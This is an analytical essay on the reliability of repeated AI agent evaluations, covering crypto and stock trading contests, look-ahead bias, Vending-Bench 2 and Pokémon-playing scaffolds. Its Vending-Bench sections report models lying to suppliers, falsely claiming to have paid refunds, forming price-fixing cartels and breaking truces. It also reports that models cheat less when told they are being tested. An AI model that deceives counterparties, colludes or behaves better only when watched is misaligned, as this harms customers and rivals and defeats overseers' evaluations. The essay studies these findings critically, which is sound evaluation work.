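Suppose the value of a trading account typically moves by 4% a day, up or down, and one day's move has no influence on the next. Independent moves accumulate with the square root of time, so the standard deviation of the return over T days is

σ_T = σ_day × √T

Over 17 days, this gives 4% × √17 ≈ 16.5%. An agent with no skill would gain or lose more than 16.5% about one time in three, and more than 33% about one time in twenty.

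A daily figure of 4% is modest for cryptocurrency. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports annualized volatility of 72% for ether and 30% for bitcoin in August and September 2025, or about 4.5% and 1.9% a day. Leverage multiplies these swings. On 20 October, Nof1's Claude agent held positions worth about $91,200 in an account worth $12,300, or 7.4 times the account's value. If those coins had all fallen by 1%, the account would have lost 7.4%.

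The smaller gaps in Season 1 mean little by this measure. Qwen3 Max beat DeepSeek by 17 percentage points, and Grok 4 beat GPT-5 by less than one. If two accounts are independent and each has a standard deviation of 16.5%, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 16.5% × √2 ≈ 23%, which is larger than either gap.

Luck could account for the entire 81-point gap between first and last place. The best and worst of six equally skilled accounts finish about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average. That is 42 points if the accounts move by 4% a day and 84 points if they move by 8%, which takes only about four times leverage on bitcoin. This doesn't prove that the gap was due to luck.

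Running all the models over the same days removes some of the luck, because a market-wide crash then hits every account. How much it removes depends on the correlation, ρ, between two accounts' returns. The difference between them has a standard deviation of

σ_T × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If two agents hold nearly the same coins, ρ might be 0.8, which would reduce the chance spread from 23 points to about 10. If one agent bets on rising prices and the other on falling prices, ρ is negative. At ρ = −0.5, the spread grows to 29 points, wider than if the two had traded in different months.

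In Season 1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro bet on falling prices much more often than the other models and took the bottom three places. The ranking may largely reflect which way prices moved in those 17 days, and the six accounts can't show which model would have won in a different period. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting a true difference of ten points between two independent accounts would take about 44 seasons of that length, or two years of continuous trading. If the two models traded alike, with ρ at 0.8, nine seasons would be enough. Either way, both model snapshots would have to remain available throughout.

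### Live tests by other groups

Yu and colleagues ran their live test for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025, so its last week overlapped with Alpha Arena. Each of 21 models divided one simulated portfolio between cash and shares in 15 large US companies, and another among ten yes-or-no bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on future events. The models could read the news. Yu and colleagues report one result per model in each market.

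All 21 models made money on shares, with returns between 1.78% and 6.25%, but 17 of them lost money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares and lost 34% on Polymarket. The models' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were almost uncorrelated between the two markets.

Four of the models also traded in Alpha Arena's first season.

| | US shares | Polymarket | Cryptocurrency futures (Alpha Arena) |
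|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +5.31% | −23.96% | −58.74% |
| Grok 4 | +4.30% | +7.38% | −57.92% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +2.46% | −4.68% | +4.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.95% | −35.15% | −45.55% |

GPT-5 did best of the four on shares and worst on cryptocurrency. Grok 4 led on Polymarket and DeepSeek on cryptocurrency. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the tests differed in leverage and access to news as well as in assets. But the three columns don't agree even roughly, so they don't support a claim that one of these models is generally the better trader. Trading style also seems to depend on the test. GPT-5's bets in Alpha Arena were a fraction of the size of Qwen3's, but Yu and colleagues class GPT-5 as risk-seeking.

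Yu and colleagues also checked whether the agents' timing mattered by recalculating the returns as if each portfolio had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket, the delay cost about 2%. On shares, a two-day delay changed the return by only 0.03%, and in the agent's favour. They conclude that the agents respond to market signals rather than acting randomly. The Polymarket result supports this, but the share result gives little reason to think that the models' daily decisions were worth much.

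Qian and colleagues built Agent Market Arena, which tests an agent's design separately from its model. They combined four designs with five models, and each combination made one simulated trading decision a day on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether from 1 August to 30 September 2025. They concluded that agents can consistently outperform buying and holding an asset, and that the design matters more than the model.

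The first claim is false for Tesla, the asset that rose most. Holding its shares returned 46.88%, more than any agent made on them. The best agent returned 40.83%, with a Sharpe ratio only slightly higher than that of holding the shares.

In the evidence for the second claim, one design, HedgeFundAgent, earned exactly the same return with all five models on every asset, including −29.15% on Tesla. Qian and colleagues attribute this to its structure, in which two managers combine the signals of sixteen sub-agents. But five different models would be unlikely to have produced identical results for two months if their answers had affected the trades, so the design probably provides no evidence about how much the model matters. The choice of model mattered a great deal in another design, TradeAgent, which returned −38.72% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and +21.91% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

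LiveTradeBench and Agent Market Arena had three models in common. On US shares, LiveTradeBench ranked GPT-4.1 first, GPT-4o second and Claude Sonnet 4 third. Agent Market Arena found the same order on Tesla with the InvestorAgent design, but with the TradeAgent design GPT-4.1 finished far behind the other two.

Agent Market Arena later hosted a competition that began on 11 May 2026, so outsiders could use the same arena with new prices. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (Rashid, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that used language models to trade Tesla and a simple fixed rule to trade bitcoin. On 4 June the bitcoin rule was ahead, with a gain of 6.4% against the Tesla system's 2.0%. Tesla shares lost almost 15% during the competition, but by late June the Tesla system had gained 13.51% and ranked first among all entries, while the bitcoin rule had lost 5.30% and ranked 13th.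 Rashid and colleagues call this reversal their central result and warn against drawing conclusions from any single snapshot.

The Tesla system returned 25.6% in a test on earlier prices, from August 2025 to May 2026, while a strategy that traded at random returned 41.7%. The random strategy ran with only one seed and presumably got lucky, but an agent that wins a single short contest may have been lucky too.

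### Look-ahead bias

Researchers who want years of data instead of weeks have to use past prices. In a backtest, an agent trades through a historical period as if it were happening now. This risks look-ahead bias, which Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) define in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* as the use of information that would not have been available at the time of the decision.

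Suppose a researcher replays January 2023 and asks a model trained on text up to 2024 whether to buy Nvidia shares. The model has probably read that the price more than tripled that year. It may recommend buying because it remembers the outcome, while giving reasons that sound like analysis. The backtest then shows a large profit that is no evidence of how the agent would do next month.

Ordinary trading programs can have look-ahead bias if someone feeds them the wrong data, but language models also bring it from their training. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), which calls this "parametric look-ahead", cites work by Benhenda in which models exactly recalled past prices from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Search tools can also introduce the bias, because an imprecise date on a stored article can put later news into the results for an earlier date (*Toward Reliable Evaluation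 of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

*MemTrial* (2026) describes an inexpensive test for the problem. It gives each model only a date, asks for the returns of several kinds of asset over the next 20 trading days, and compares the answers with the actual returns for dates before and after the model's training data ends. A model that does well only on the earlier dates is remembering. But *FINCOSMOS* (2026) reports that a model's knowledge can end months before the date its maker gives. In that case, splitting the results at the official date would count some months the model never read about as months it remembers, and so underestimate how much it relies on memory.

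The safest backtests use prices too recent for the model to have read about. StockBench did this with share prices from March to July 2025, and most of its agents failed to beat buying and holding. Barton and colleagues instead saved 416 situations from their own agents' live trading and gave the same ones to several leading models. The quality of the decisions was statistically indistinguishable across models, though some model families were much more consistent in their choices than others. This kind of replay tests each decision separately under fixed market conditions, so it can't show how the effects of a month of decisions would have accumulated.

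### Published agents over twenty years

Li and colleagues built a backtesting system called FINSABER and used it to re-test two published trading agents with public code, FinMem and FinAgent. They began with October 2022 to April 2023, the period for which the FinMem paper had reported strong results.

| | FinMem, as reported | FinMem re-run with GPT-4o mini | FinMem re-run with GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
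|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 43.1% |
| Amazon | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.2% |
| Average | 31.6% | 12.0% | 3.6% | 7.6% |

The average gain shrank by about 60% with GPT-4o mini and almost 90% with GPT-4o. This was not quite a direct replication, because FinMem dates from 2023, before either model existed, and Li and colleagues had to choose their own trading fees, which earlier studies had left out. The gap could come from the model, the fees, chance or the original figures, and one re-run per model isn't enough to tell which. Still, a result that depends so heavily on details missing from the paper is of little use to anyone who wants to trade with it.

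Li and colleagues also note that FinMem's return on Microsoft fell from a 23% gain to a 22% loss when the test period grew by two months. They took the second figure from a paper about FinCon, a rival agent, so the two runs may differ in more than the length of the test period.

The longer tests covered 2004 to 2024. On Tesla, both agents still earned more than the 37.8% a year from holding the shares, with FinAgent at 59.8% and FinMem at 42.2%, though neither difference was statistically significant. On Netflix, holding the shares earned 23.9% a year, more than either agent.

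Tesla and Netflix are famous because they did well, so a test that uses them starts with winners. Leaving out companies that failed or dropped off the market creates survivorship bias, which makes almost any strategy look better. Li and colleagues therefore drew five companies at random for each year from historical S&P 500 lists, which include companies that later disappeared. Across the resulting 91 companies, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. Both agents' shortfalls were statistically significant.

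On shares chosen for their recent gains, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its average Sharpe ratio was much lower, at 0.10 against 0.38. Li and colleagues then split the returns into beta, the part that comes from following the market, and alpha, the part that might reflect skill. They could not distinguish either agent's alpha from zero. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a later benchmark, reaches the same conclusion.

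The agents also timed their risks badly. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding. In years when it fell by at least 20%, FinAgent averaged −0.38 and buying and holding averaged −0.28. FinMem did worse than FinAgent in both kinds of year.

FINSABER does not remove look-ahead bias from the models, whose training data could have covered much of the test period. Li and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since any leak should have helped the agents, which still lost. This is a good argument against the published claims for FinMem and FinAgent, but it applies less to newer models. If a 2026 model did well on the same twenty years, look-ahead bias could explain the result, because its training data would cover every one of those years.

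## The same test on successive models

Trading tests are hard to compare because a market never repeats, but the makers of a simulated shop can rerun the same year under the same rules for each new model. Andon Labs does this with Vending-Bench 2, the successor to its original vending simulation, and lists 63 models on its leaderboard. Each entry tests a different model, so the entries are not repeats of one experiment.

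Suppose the library simulates its snack shop with a newer model. The old agent stopped reordering after a late delivery, but the new one keeps reordering. The library has learned something about the new model, but not whether its original finding was sound. The old model may have nearly always stopped reordering after a late delivery, and its maker may since have trained the habit away. Or it may have stopped in only one month out of twenty, and the library happened to see that month. The library would need more runs of the old snapshot to tell which explanation is right.

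If the new model also stops reordering, the behaviour is less likely to be a fluke, because the fluke would have to happen twice. The library could then say that the behaviour persists across two generations, but it still wouldn't know how often the old model behaved that way.

### A simulated year

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the original test's basic business and $500 starting balance, but gives the agent a simulated year. Andon Labs also added problems it had encountered with its real vending machines. Suppliers may overcharge or change the terms, deliveries may arrive late, trusted suppliers may go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts.

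In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a five-run average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Epoch AI quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average.

Each score has a margin, such as ± $2,094 for Opus 5 and ± $1,181 for Opus 4.7, but the leaderboard doesn't define it. If the margin is the standard deviation of single runs, Opus 4.7's lead of $2,919 over Opus 4.6 is about 3.6 times its typical chance error. If it is the error of the five-run average, the lead is only about 1.6 times the chance error, and luck could explain it. The $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is negligible either way. The number of runs is also uncertain, because Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the same averages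 for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 but attributes them to six runs each.

Andon Labs also fits a line through the record-setting models, and the line rises by $822 a month. A line through records can only go up, because a newer model that does worse is left out. Progress within one company's models is less steady. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 made $9,235, about $1,900 less than Opus 5.

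In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents each run a machine at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance, so rivals can profit by agreeing to keep prices high, and each can profit further by breaking the agreement.

### Lies, refunds and cartels

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018 in February 2026, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes some of its methods. The agent falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund, deceived suppliers about its purchase history and tried to coordinate prices with competitors. In Arena, it formed a price-fixing cartel, which Futurism also reported.

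Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and it paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) groups Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, and reports that these models created cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

In May, Andon Labs found no instance in Opus 4.8 of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in the three earlier models. The agent still fixed prices, though less often. In one game it raised its main drinks prices by about 34% under an agreement, and it often threatened rivals with a price war if they strayed from the agreed price.

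The improvement lasted less than two weeks. On 9 June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a partial step back. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper distributor and planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer whose prices it could control. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization". But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

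Opus 5 went further in July. It invented quotes, and in Arena it paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It joined or proposed cartels in all six games and broke 11 truces with rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Opus 5 ignored valid complaints but, unlike Opus 4.6, did not promise refunds and then fail to pay them.

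OpenAI's models had a cleaner record at first. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to its suppliers and refunded every customer. Andon Labs did not see GPT-5.6 Sol lie to suppliers, but the model did deceive its rivals. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

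| Model | Lied to suppliers | Refunds | Price-fixing | Solo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Lied about paying | Yes | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Paid none | Yes | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | No lies found | Yes, less often | Much lower than Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | No count reported | Yes, started by Fable 5 | Lower than Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | $8.54 in six Arena games | In all six Arena games | $11,182 |
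| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | Refused | None | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | Paid all | Sometimes | $7,524 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None seen | No count reported | Proposed a floor, then undercut it | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | No count reported | None | $14,428 |

The September results differed from earlier ones for both companies. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had never paid for.

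Opus 5.5 continued to lie to suppliers. In one run it paid $1.35 per soda but told a rival wholesaler that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused to give. The wholesaler matched the invented price. In another run it took about 21% off the prices it had paid and presented the results as its previous supplier's rates.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible, but comparing generations also requires applying the same rule to every model and, ideally, having someone reread the old logs without knowing which model wrote them.

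The evidence that lying to suppliers persisted across models is fairly strong. Andon Labs found it in five of the six Claude models in the table, over more than seven months. The evidence that Opus 4.8 had stopped lying is weaker, because an agent that lies in nearly half its runs could still produce five clean ones. Opus 4.8 was also a poor negotiator that accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7's, and an agent that bargains less has fewer occasions to invent a quote. More runs of Opus 4.8 would show whether the clean result was typical of it, which Fable 5's behaviour can't show.

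### Nine cartels against four

Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. These runs used other business simulations that Andon Labs has internally, not Vending-Bench. In the five Arena games that Andon Labs reported, Fable 5 started every cartel. Andon Labs noted that five games were few and ran 24 more simulations to make a slightly stronger claim.

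Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small counts. It starts from the assumption that the model makes no difference. There were 24 runs and 13 cartels, so the test asks how often a random assignment of the 13 cartels to the 24 runs would give Fable 5 as many as nine. The probability that exactly k of the cartels land in Fable 5's twelve runs is

P(k) = C(12, k) × C(12, 13 − k) / C(24, 13)

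where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 2,496,144 ways to place the cartels. Fable 5 gets exactly nine in 108,900 of them and ten or more in 15,324. The chance of nine or more is therefore 124,224 / 2,496,144, or 4.98%. A result equally lopsided in the other direction, with Opus 4.8 forming nine, is just as likely. The two-sided p-value, which counts both directions, is 0.0995, or about 0.10.

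The comparison does not establish, at the usual 5% level, that Fable 5 colludes more than Opus 4.8. The one-sided p-value of 0.0498 falls just below that threshold, but a one-sided test is appropriate only if the researcher committed in advance to testing for a change in that direction. The runs also don't show that the models are alike, since they are compatible with a cartel rate of 43% to 95% for Fable 5 and 10% to 65% for Opus 4.8. If the true rates were 75% and 33%, about 25 runs of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

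Andon Labs suggested that Fable 5 colluded more partly because it talked more. It sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. But the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8. This suggests a real difference in behaviour, although emails within one run are not independent of each other.

Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer runs. Opus 5 took part in cartels in six of six Arena games, and Opus 5.5 in none of four. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.005, so luck is a poor explanation. However, the two models faced different opponents, which weakens the comparison.

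### Opponents from different generations

The environment in solo runs of Vending-Bench 2 changes little from one model to the next. In Arena, the other agents are a large part of the environment, and Andon Labs usually chooses current models for them. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. None of the three models in the later round colluded, so Opus 5.5 may have received fewer invitations to collude than Opus 5. Its thirty or so private rejections of collusion are better evidence that the model itself had changed than the absence of collusion in that round.

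GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels when it competed with Opus 4.7, but under the same name it never accepted an offer to collude in the later games against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The change in opponents may explain the difference, or the small number of games may, and these results can't show which.

Andon Labs could remove this problem by entering the same two old snapshots as fixed opponents in every round, alongside a round of current models. Each new model would then face the same offers from the same kinds of rivals. Repeating the old snapshots would also show whether the earlier findings about them hold up.

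News reports have sometimes mixed up the two versions of the test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) credited Opus 5 with the highest average balance in the July competition, at $11,182, but that was its average from solo runs. Anyone trying to replicate that figure in Arena would be comparing two different tests.

Anthropic's own audits ranked the Claude generations differently. According to TechFeed, Anthropic's release materials for Opus 5 reported the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models and rated it less prone to misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Andon Labs had found no deception in Opus 4.8 and plenty in Opus 5. These results could both be right, since Andon Labs tested the models in a contest for profit. Any claim that Opus 5 is more honest than Opus 4.8 therefore has to specify the test.

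### One prompt for every generation

Testing successive models with an identical setup can be unfair, because the same instructions or settings can suit one model and handicap the next. Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. At the "Max" reasoning setting, which lets a model think longest before acting, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and often left its machine mostly empty.

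Andon Labs was surprised enough to run the test again at "High", one of the lower settings. Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max", Opus 4.8 had used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 did at its own "Max" setting, so its working memory filled up sooner and the scaffold had to summarize it more than twice as often. Andon Labs hypothesizes that the agent forgot more as a result. It also tested Fable 5 at several settings, and the model scored about the same at all of them.

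The label "Max" stayed the same while the amount of thinking behind it grew fivefold. A researcher could hold the label, the number of tokens or the money spent constant, and each choice could rank the models differently. A researcher could instead tune the setup for each model, but then every model needs the same number of attempts. If only disappointing models are retried with a second setting and the better score counts, those models get an extra chance to score well.

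Instructions about profit raise the same question. When Andon Labs tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, its prompt told them to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, which one model may interpret as permission to lie and another as ordinary encouragement. The Arena prompt for Mythos Preview also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on that model's safety report. Such a threat could increase misconduct in a model that takes it seriously but have no effect on one that treats it as part of a game.

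The models' reasons for behaving well may differ too. Andon Labs observed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had rejected collusion on grounds of ethics and integrity, whereas Opus 4.8 seemed to decline when it expected a penalty. In one run, Opus 4.8 noted that Arena has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that price coordination wasn't against the rules, and agreed to the deal. If that is typical, adding one sentence about penalties to the prompt could change Opus 4.8's results a lot and Sonnet 4.5's very little. Testing this would require running each model with several versions of the prompt.

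### Models that know the test

A published test also becomes less useful over time because later models may have been trained on text about it. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, identified Vending-Bench 2 as a test and reproduced details from the paper behind it, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an agent that treated a supplier going out of business as a possible trap and complaining customers as possible exam questions. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts, and ranked twelfth.

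Some of its suspicions were correct, since Andon Labs' public description of the test warns that suppliers may cheat or close. But this didn't improve its score. Backlund and Petersson described the original simulation in 2025, before any of these Claude models existed, so other models may also have been trained on the paper without mentioning it.

Whether a model recognises a test matters more for misconduct than for profit, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. A direct check is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one line to a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with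 it, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

A researcher who ran only the version with the line would have seen cheating fall from 53% to 7% in one generation. Without the line, it fell from 57% to 34%. The post covers a couple of days' work on one deliberately obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in a separate, ordinary coding task, so the drop in cheating may apply mainly to situations that look like tests.

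Anthropic has measured the same trend in its own models. Its researchers read the models' internal activity during safety audits and estimate the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The estimates were 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without those, nobody can subtract the effect of awareness from a comparison between generations.

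Vending-Bench 2 would be a good place to measure how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Andon Labs could write a second version with a different business, new product names and reworded instructions, and run both versions on the same model snapshots. If a new model lies less than its predecessor in the original version but just as often in the new one, the likely reason would be that it recognized the original.

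### The same name, a different model

A model can also change without a new name. If its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, companies other than its maker can host it. They may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, limit how much text the model can read, or convert its output into tool commands differently. An experimenter who records only the model's name will miss these differences.

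Kimi K2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became the best-known example in 2025. Users complained that it handled tools worse through some hosts than through Moonshot's own service. Moonshot published a test that sends the same requests to different hosts, and some hosts produced many more malformed tool commands than Moonshot's service. Two laboratories could therefore run "Kimi K2" with identical instructions and get different scores, even if neither made a mistake.

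Small differences between hosts add up over a simulated year. If an agent makes 2,000 tool calls and one host garbles 1% of them, about 20 calls will fail. Most agents would try again, but one bad day can derail a long run, as happened several times in the original vending test. Researchers who use open models should run the old and new models through the same host, or compare hosts with a few identical requests, before they attribute a gap to a new model generation.

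Closed models can have the same problem. When Fable 5 refused a request, Anthropic's optional fallback had Opus 4.8 answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of independent tests that included these fallback answers, but significantly lower where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. In a long shop run with the fallback on, Opus 4.8 might write a few of the replies, and the results would be recorded as Fable 5's. Experimenters should log which model answered each request.

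### When the old model is gone

A fresh run on the original snapshot is the only direct test of an old result, and it can be done only until the developer withdraws the model. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave almost four months' notice for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first Project Vend shop, announcing the retirement in October 2025 and withdrawing the model from its own developer service in February 2026. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its developer service, and did so three months later, less than five months after the model's release.

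Sixty days is enough time to repeat a simulation, but not a shop experiment that needs three months of customers. A simulated year costs about $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so twenty final runs would be affordable at about $9,500 or $2,100. Andon Labs could run such a batch whenever a company announces a model's retirement. The runs would show how often the old model misbehaved, and later researchers could compare new behaviour with the published logs.

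In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible in principle to repeat experiments on those models later, but outsiders can't use the stored weights. The promise would do more for replication if researchers could apply to run retired models. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for its models, which helps people plan but doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to run a model after its shutdown.

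Open weights solve the problem of withdrawal, because anyone can keep a copy and run it years later. The researcher still has to save the hosting software and its settings, and pay for hardware large enough to run the model. Other parts of Vending-Bench 2 could also change. If it uses a hosted model to write the wholesalers' replies, as the original test did, those replies could change even if the tested model stayed the same. Its agents also search the live internet for wholesalers, so a repeat in 2028 would need saved search results as well as saved weights.

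## Game worlds and the software around the model

Unlike live web search results, a game file stays the same over time. Anyone with a copy of *Pokémon Red*, first released in 1996, can start in the same bedroom and find the same trainers in the same places. The player explores a map, catches creatures called Pokémon and fights turn-based battles, and must win eight gym badges before facing the final opponents. The best-known AI projects also freeze the game while the model thinks, so slow replies don't put it at a disadvantage. Runs can still differ by chance because the game uses random numbers for wild encounters and attacks. The bigger obstacle to comparing runs is that nearly every project built its own scaffold, the software around the model.

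### What each scaffold supplied

Models in 2025 read the Game Boy's coarse graphics badly, so developers gave them part of the game information as text. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared the main scaffolds from around mid-2025.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given with each screenshot | Location, walkable tiles, team statistics | Positions of objects, tile types, which tiles are walkable | Location, team statistics, money, tile colours |
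| Finding a route | Path-finding tool | Helper agent for paths, code the model writes | Map the model builds itself |
| Memory | Summaries in files, knowledge base | Notepad, map markers | Goal tracker, notepad |
| Builder | David Hershey of Anthropic | Joel Zhang, an independent developer | Community project, not OpenAI |

Zhang's scaffold gave Gemini more help than Claude's scaffold gave Claude. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, the software read the game's memory, mapped every tile the player had explored and labelled each by type, such as ground or water. Every 100 turns it replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 25 turns a second copy of Gemini checked the play for mistakes. Two more copies had special instructions, one for planning paths and one for puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. Zhang once removed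 the screenshots for part of the game and the agent played about as well, so Gemini was mostly playing a text version of it.

Popular comparisons between models are weak because the software around each model differs. In 2025 Gemini looked far ahead of Claude, having taken about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000, but *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon?* traces much of the gap to Gemini's text labels and map. Projects also differed in whether they counted steps, actions or turns, and one of these might contain a single button press or a long sequence.

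Two models from the same company make a somewhat better comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for the earlier o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. The difference is evidence that GPT-5 is the better model only if both runs used the same scaffold.

### Two completions of *Pokémon Blue*

Zhang began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at *Pokémon Blue*, the sister game to *Red*, on 28 March 2025. The agent finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours. Zhang started a second run on 22 May, which took 406.5 hours, about half as long. Google's report gives both figures and lists several differences between the runs.

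| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |
| Model snapshot | Experimental version of 25 March | Preview version of 6 May |
| Scaffold | Zhang changed it as problems came up | Fixed |
| Instructions | Ordinary | Also told to play as a complete newcomer |
| First Pokémon | Squirtle | Squirtle |
| Seafoam Islands, a hard optional dungeon | Skipped | Completed |
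| Attempts needed in the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game again in the second run, this time without any changes to the scaffold along the way. This was worth checking because, in the first run, Zhang had added the boulder helper after Gemini solved two of the four puzzles in the last dungeon and slowed down on the third.

The second run did not replicate the first run's time of 813 hours, which is hard to interpret because the agent's tools changed during the run. The time saved in the second run can't be credited to the better scaffold alone, because the model snapshot and the instructions changed as well. The new instructions were a response to the model's false memories of the game. During the first phase of the project, Gemini spent many hours looking for a drink called Tea, which exists only in a later remake. According to Google's report, the instruction to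 play as a newcomer prevented several such errors, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge in a few places.

The same developer carried out both runs, so the second was not an independent replication. It is also a single run, and one early choice can add a lot of time. In another run, Gemini chose the fire-type Charmander as its first Pokémon, lost to a gym leader who uses water types, and spent more than 24 hours training for the rematch. That is about 6% of the second run's total time. The stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), included a request that viewers not treat it as a benchmark.

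### One scaffold, several models

Zhang later ran a cleaner comparison, described in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, in which both models played the same game in the same scaffold at the same time. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half the turns and with about 60% fewer tokens. The largest gap came in a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro avoided the pits until it ran out of safer ideas, then stepped into one and cleared the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept repeating its wrong assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get the badge. Each model had only one run, so it is unknown how often Gemini 2.5 Pro would get stuck there.

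The two models' scaffolds also soon diverged. By then Zhang had replaced the ready-made helpers with tools that let the model write its own scripts and helper agents, and each model revised its own set as it played. A model can damage this kind of scaffold. During an earlier run of *Yellow Legacy*, a fan-made version of *Pokémon Yellow*, Gemini wrote a script to choose a destination from a menu and saved a note telling itself to trust the script. It then called the script in a format the scaffold didn't accept, and was stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

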